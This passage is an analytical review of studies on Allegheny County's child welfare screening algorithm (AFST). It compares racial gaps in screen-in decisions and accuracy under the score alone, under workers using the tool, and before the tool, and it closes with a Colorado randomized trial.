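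Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to measure how much of the racial gap in workers' screening decisions was unjustified. They compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which they defined as entering foster care within six months if left at home. They could only calculate a range because the county never learns what would have happened at home to the children it investigates. They estimate that after the tool was introduced, workers were still about 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to screen in referrals involving Black children than those involving white children with the same potential for maltreatment. If this is right, differences in need explain little of the gap that remained in workers' decisions. However, the measure relies on foster care placement, which the agency influences, and the estimate does not show how much of the larger gap under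 the score-only rule was justified.

The county's main complaint was that it had never used the score-only rule. Erin Dalton, the director of its human services department, told the Associated Press that the scenario was "so removed from the manner in which this tool has been implemented" (*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022). The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) later repeated that it designed the tool to complement human decisions, not replace them. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, call the comparison "purely theoretical".

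Cheng and colleagues describe the rule of following the score alone as hypothetical and explain that they studied it because critics feared full automation. Logan Stapleton, one of the lead authors, told the Associated Press that other agencies differed in how far they wanted to automate. Dalton agreed that a county could automate fully but thought it unlikely, because it would make no sense. The comparison is also relevant to how the county used the tool, since the high-risk protocol is a partial version of the rule. In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children triggered the protocol. Cheng and colleagues advise caution about this kind of "soft" automation too, because it may discourage useful disagreement. The comparison cannot show whether Black families were better or worse off than they would have been without any score.

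Some critics reject the question of whether the AFST produces fair outcomes. The writer J. Khadijah Abdurahman has cited it as an example of a debate that leaves the structural problems untouched, and Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar of race and child welfare, has made a similar criticism of predictive tools. On this view, an agency that investigates and separates too many Black families remains unacceptable even if its software meets a statistical standard. Cheng and colleagues still see some value in measuring the tool's effects, but they concede that their paper leaves out the wider political and economic setting.

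The ACLU also declines to judge whether the tool is fair, and argues that its technical design amounts to policy that the public never debated. The audit found that giving each household the score of its highest-scoring child widened racial differences. Under the county's later protocols, 33% of households with a Black member would have been labeled high risk, compared with 20% of other households. When the auditors retrained a version 2 model without juvenile probation records, its accuracy, measured as the area under the curve, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, and the share of families with such records that it labeled high risk fell by more than 10%. The county could therefore have reduced some of the score's disparities before workers had to decide whether to disagree with it.

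## Whether workers were less accurate, and what the tool itself changed

A narrower racial gap would not be worth having if workers achieved it by making worse decisions. Accuracy was one of the main arguments for the AFST, and the county's own ethical review called the tool "more accurate than any alternative". Cheng and colleagues quote that claim and tested it on the same decisions they had used to measure the screen-in gap. At first, the score appeared more accurate than the workers.

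### Accuracy by score

Cheng and colleagues count a decision to screen a child in as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. A decision to screen out is correct if neither happened. By this measure, the score-only rule was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. On referrals from January 2015 to July 2016, before workers had the tool, the rule would also have been more accurate than they were, by 55.2% to 49.7%. However, the rule's accuracy differed by 13.5 percentage points between Black and white children, compared with 5.4 points for the workers.

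The overall figures combine very different results for high and low scores. The table below averages the paper's results for individual scores. The paper has no results for scores of 10 to 14, so that row comes from subtracting the other two rows from the totals.

| Score | Children | Rule correct | Workers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 8,950 | 89% | 62% |
| 10 to 14 | 11,778 | 85% | 50% |
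| 15 to 20 | 31,022 | 27% | 40% |

Workers were more accurate than the rule at every score from 15 up and less accurate at every score from 1 to 9. Among the high scores, the gap was largest at 15, where the rule was right for 16.7% of children and workers were right for 48.1%. For the 15,182 children who triggered the high-risk protocol, investigating every child would have been the right decision for 32.1%, while workers made the right decision for 37.5%.

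Most of the pattern reflects how common the outcomes were, so it is weak evidence that workers were good at spotting false alarms and bad at leaving low-risk families alone. Only 27% of the children whom the rule screens in had either outcome, so even a random decision to screen one out would usually count as an improvement. About nine in ten low-scoring children had neither outcome, so a random decision to screen one in would usually count as a mistake.

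### Why the measure is weak

The outcomes also depend on the screening decision. Suppose a child scores 17 and workers screen the referral out. The rule would have required an investigation, but the researchers can only see what happened without one. The child was probably less likely to enter foster care, which makes the rule look wrong, and more likely to be the subject of a new report, which makes it look right. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort their estimate for the rule. Investigations that did take place raise a similar problem. If one helps a family enough that the child stays at home and nobody calls again, the decision to investigate counts as an error.

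Another problem is that screening out every child would score well on this measure. Cheng and colleagues do not calculate how many entries had a bad outcome, meaning foster care or a quick re-referral, but their figures allow it. Their appendix implies that about 8,400 of the 31,022 children with high scores had one. An accuracy of 51.0% means the rule was right for about 26,400 of all 51,750 entries, so about 18,000 of its correct decisions were screen-outs. The rule screened out 20,728 children, so about 2,700 of them had a bad outcome. That makes about 11,100 entries with a bad outcome, or 21.5% of the total.

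A hotline that screened out every child would therefore have been about 78% accurate, well above both the rule and the workers. A coin toss, at 50%, would also have beaten the workers. Nobody would run a hotline in either of these ways. The measure gives equal weight to an unnecessary investigation and a missed child in danger, and because bad outcomes are fairly rare, those who investigate least tend to score best.

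This also explains most of the racial gap in accuracy. If decisions had no relation to outcomes, and 21.5% of children in both groups had a bad outcome, accuracy would depend only on the share of children screened in, s:

accuracy = 0.215s + 0.785(1 − s)

Each additional percentage point of screen-ins would then lower accuracy by 0.57 points. The rule's 20-point screen-in gap would produce an accuracy gap of about 11 points, and the workers' 9-point gap would produce one of about 5. These are close to the paper's 13.5 and 5.4 points, so the accuracy gaps add little information beyond the screen-in gaps.

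The corrected data from the county reversed the overall result. Stapleton and colleagues found that the rule was right for 48.4% of children and the workers for 50.4%. Much of the reversal probably arose because workers in the new data investigated fewer children than the rule would have. The racial gaps in accuracy barely changed, at 13.6 and 5.8 points. The researchers no longer believed they could say whether the tool or the workers were more accurate, even at predicting the tool's own targets. They also repeated that workers were mostly judging immediate safety, so grading them on placement and re-referral tests them on outcomes they weren't trying to predict.

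### The gap before and after August 2016

Judging whether the AFST itself made decisions more equal requires a comparison with the decisions workers made before they had a score. In the original data, workers screened in 52.5% of Black children and 41.2% of white children between January 2015 and July 2016, a gap of 11.3 points. After the tool was introduced, the gap was about 9 points.

Cheng and colleagues did not credit the tool with this change. The county had introduced it for all discretionary referrals at once, which left no similar referrals without a score for comparison. Pennsylvania had also amended its child protection law at the end of 2014, which could still have been affecting who made reports and what they reported. The families in the later referrals may also have been different. And the score alone was more unequal than workers' decisions had been without it, so it is unclear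 how following it would have narrowed the gap. Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the score may have made workers reflect on their own biases, or that workers and the tool had different biases that partly cancelled out. Workers may also have made decisions much as they had before.

The question became less pressing with the corrected data, which showed almost no change to explain. Stapleton and colleagues found screen-in rates of 50.5% and 42.7% before the tool and almost the same rates afterwards, with the gap between them going from 7.8 to 7.1 percentage points. The original data had also suggested that the share of children investigated rose by about 10 percentage points once workers had the tool, but this increase disappeared in the corrected data.

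### The county's 2019 evaluation

The county had already commissioned an evaluation from two Stanford University researchers. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. It left out the tool's first four months because the county initially restricted which families could receive a score.

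Their main method was an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the monthly rates before a change and tests whether the line's level or slope shifts at the change. They also compared simple averages and ran regressions that adjusted for the children's ages, households and risk scores.

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, such as opening a case for services, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. The share of screen-ins that were accurate rose from 42.9% to 46.6%, though the improvement faded somewhat over time. Since investigators do not see the score, the rise is some evidence that workers were choosing better cases to investigate. The share of screened-out children with no new report within 60 days fell slightly, from 85.0% to 84.3%.

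Nearly all of the improvement in screen-in accuracy was for white children, for whom it rose from 39.3% to 46.4%. For Black children, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 47.3% before and 47.5% after. The uneven gains nearly closed a racial gap, because investigations of white children had previously been less likely to lead to anything.

The evaluation's screen-in rates are harder to interpret. The rate fell from 53.1% to 50.3% for Black children and from 43.7% to 42.9% for white children, which narrowed the gap by about 2 points. But both rates had been falling before the tool arrived, and faster for Black children. The tool largely halted the decline, most noticeably for Black children. If the earlier trends had continued, the gap might have narrowed further without the AFST. Such trends rarely continue indefinitely, though, so any estimate of the tool's effect on the gap depends heavily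 on what one assumes would have happened without it.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that the tool had a modest positive effect on some outcomes, with no large or consistent differences between racial groups. They could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other changes that came with it. The county had stopped requiring field screens for all children aged 4 to 6. Call screeners had mainly gathered information for supervisors, but they had begun to play a larger part in recommending decisions.

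### A longer comparison, from 2010 to 2019

Rittenhouse and colleagues make the strongest case that the tool itself reduced racial disparities. They analyzed 79,725 General Protective Services referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, leaving out truancy court referrals and families with active cases. They counted each referral once, however many children it included, and classed it as Black if at least one child was Black.

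They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. In their simplest version, the screen-in rate fell by 4.0 percentage points for Black referrals after the tool arrived and by 0.7 points for white referrals:

change in the gap = (−4.0) − (−0.7) = −3.3 points

The gap had been 10.9 points before, so it fell by almost a third. When the researchers also adjusted for the allegations, the type of reporter, the children's ages and the risk score, the gap fell by 3.1 points, from 6.4.

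Subtracting the change for white referrals removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shortage of investigators. The result still depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the tool, the two screen-in rates would have risen or fallen together. The researchers could not observe this directly, so they checked whether the gap had already been narrowing before 2016. They found no consistent earlier trend, although their quarterly estimates were noisy. In the annual estimates, the gap narrowed sharply in 2016 and then partly widened again, so the average of 3.3 points may overstate the lasting effect on referrals as a whole.

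The effect was larger and more lasting among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. Most of these referrals fall under the high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default, and the researchers think this left less room for human bias. The larger change among the highest scores also supports their causal claim, since any other explanation would have to account for it. But it complicates Cheng and colleagues' warning about "soft" automation, because the default that could discourage useful disagreement may also be the part of the system that narrowed the gap most.

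Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the tool's launch did not coincide with other changes in how the county screened referrals. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 evaluation, which describes new rules on field screens and a larger role for call screeners. Those changes would bias the estimate only if they affected Black and white families differently. That is possible, but neither study tested it directly.

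### Removals from home and missed cases

The same study found that the racial gap in removals also shrank. Before the tool, Black referrals were about 3.7 points more likely than white ones to lead to a child's removal within three months. After it was introduced, the gap fell by 1.9 points. As a stricter test, the researchers used CPS referrals as a control group, since the score cannot affect whether the county investigates them. If some wider effort had made removals more equal, the gap should have narrowed among CPS referrals too.

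With this control, the estimated fall was 1.7 points, about half the earlier gap. The evidence is weaker than for screening because the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3.5 points to essentially no change. The county had also deleted its older CPS records, so this analysis starts in 2015. The caseworkers involved in removals do not see the score, so any effect would have to come through which families the county investigates.

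A smaller gap could still be harmful if it came from missing more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at referrals that workers screened out but that led to a removal within six months. The rate of these missed cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white referrals and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black referrals. Investigations with no removal within six months also became slightly less common overall in both groups. They became more common among the highest-scoring referrals, as expected when a protocol sends more of these families to investigation. Whether that was a drawback depends on whether the investigations helped families or only intruded on them.

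These before-and-after comparisons are simpler than the main analysis, and they treat removal as a sign of severe maltreatment. The researchers admit that some removals are mistaken, but argue that the tool probably did not change how often this happens. Their estimate of the unjustified gap in screening also fell, from about 9–10 points before the tool to 6–7 points after it.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, among 29 call screeners, the racial gap in screen-in rates varied less from one screener to another after the tool arrived. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2019 evaluation found no significant change in consistency among 11 screeners, but it required at least 350 referrals per screener in each period, which left too few screeners to detect much. Rittenhouse and colleagues required only 20, and a gap calculated from 20 referrals can be large by chance.

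Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also have connections relevant to their result. They helped build the AFST, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. They disclose this, and other researchers can ask the county for the data. Still, nobody without a connection to the tool has yet reproduced their result over the full period, and the corrected data in Stapleton and colleagues' analysis show a much smaller change.

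### Why both findings can be true

Cheng and colleagues found that decisions by workers using the tool were less unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that workers' decisions were less unequal with the tool than without it. These findings are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. The table shows the screen-in gap in each case, in percentage points.

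| Study | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, original data | 11.3 | 8.9 | 20.0 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | 9.4 | 7.4 | Not estimated |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |

In every row, workers with the tool have the smallest gap. The score could have improved some decisions, especially for children with the highest scores, even though following it for every child would have made the overall gap much larger.

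The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last one counts referrals while the others count children, and its "before" period starts five years earlier. The gap between workers and the score alone is about 11 points in both datasets that include it. The change from before to after the tool is much smaller, from 0.7 to 3.3 points, and depends on the period and on which referrals the researchers include.

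Rittenhouse and colleagues reasonably call the larger contrast theoretical, because it cannot measure the effect of introducing the AFST. But their own comparison measures the tool and human discretion together, so it cannot show what would happen if the county reduced that discretion.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

A randomized trial avoids many of the problems with before-and-after comparisons. Grimon and Mills (2026) describe one in *Better Together?*, which they ran in a Colorado county with a similar tool that also predicts foster care placement on a scale from 1 to 20. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. They could consult the score for a random set of families, and did in at least 73% of those decisions. The sample size was 4,681.

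Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospitalizations for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Injury hospitalizations are better evidence about safety than placements or re-referrals, because the child welfare agency does not decide who goes to hospital with an injury. Workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but their discussion notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

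Access to the score also reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children. Workers without the score investigated these children at much higher rates than other low-scoring children. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, compared with about half of the referrals in Allegheny County, and Grimon and Mills advise caution about this result. Estimated racial disparities in harm also shrank, but the change was not statistically significant.

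The researchers could not let the algorithm decide alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone on both safety and equity. This conclusion broadly agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding on disparities and is based on a better measure of harm, but it still relies on an estimate of an untested policy.

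Grimon and Mills's trial had no equivalent of Allegheny County's high-risk protocol, so it suggests that a score can help without a default decision. Scores may not help everywhere. In transcripts from a separate trial in Douglas County, Colorado, Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases, among 207 reports, in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. Vaithianathan's research center developed the Colorado tools, and Grimon and Mills describe their trial as part of a wider research program that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead.
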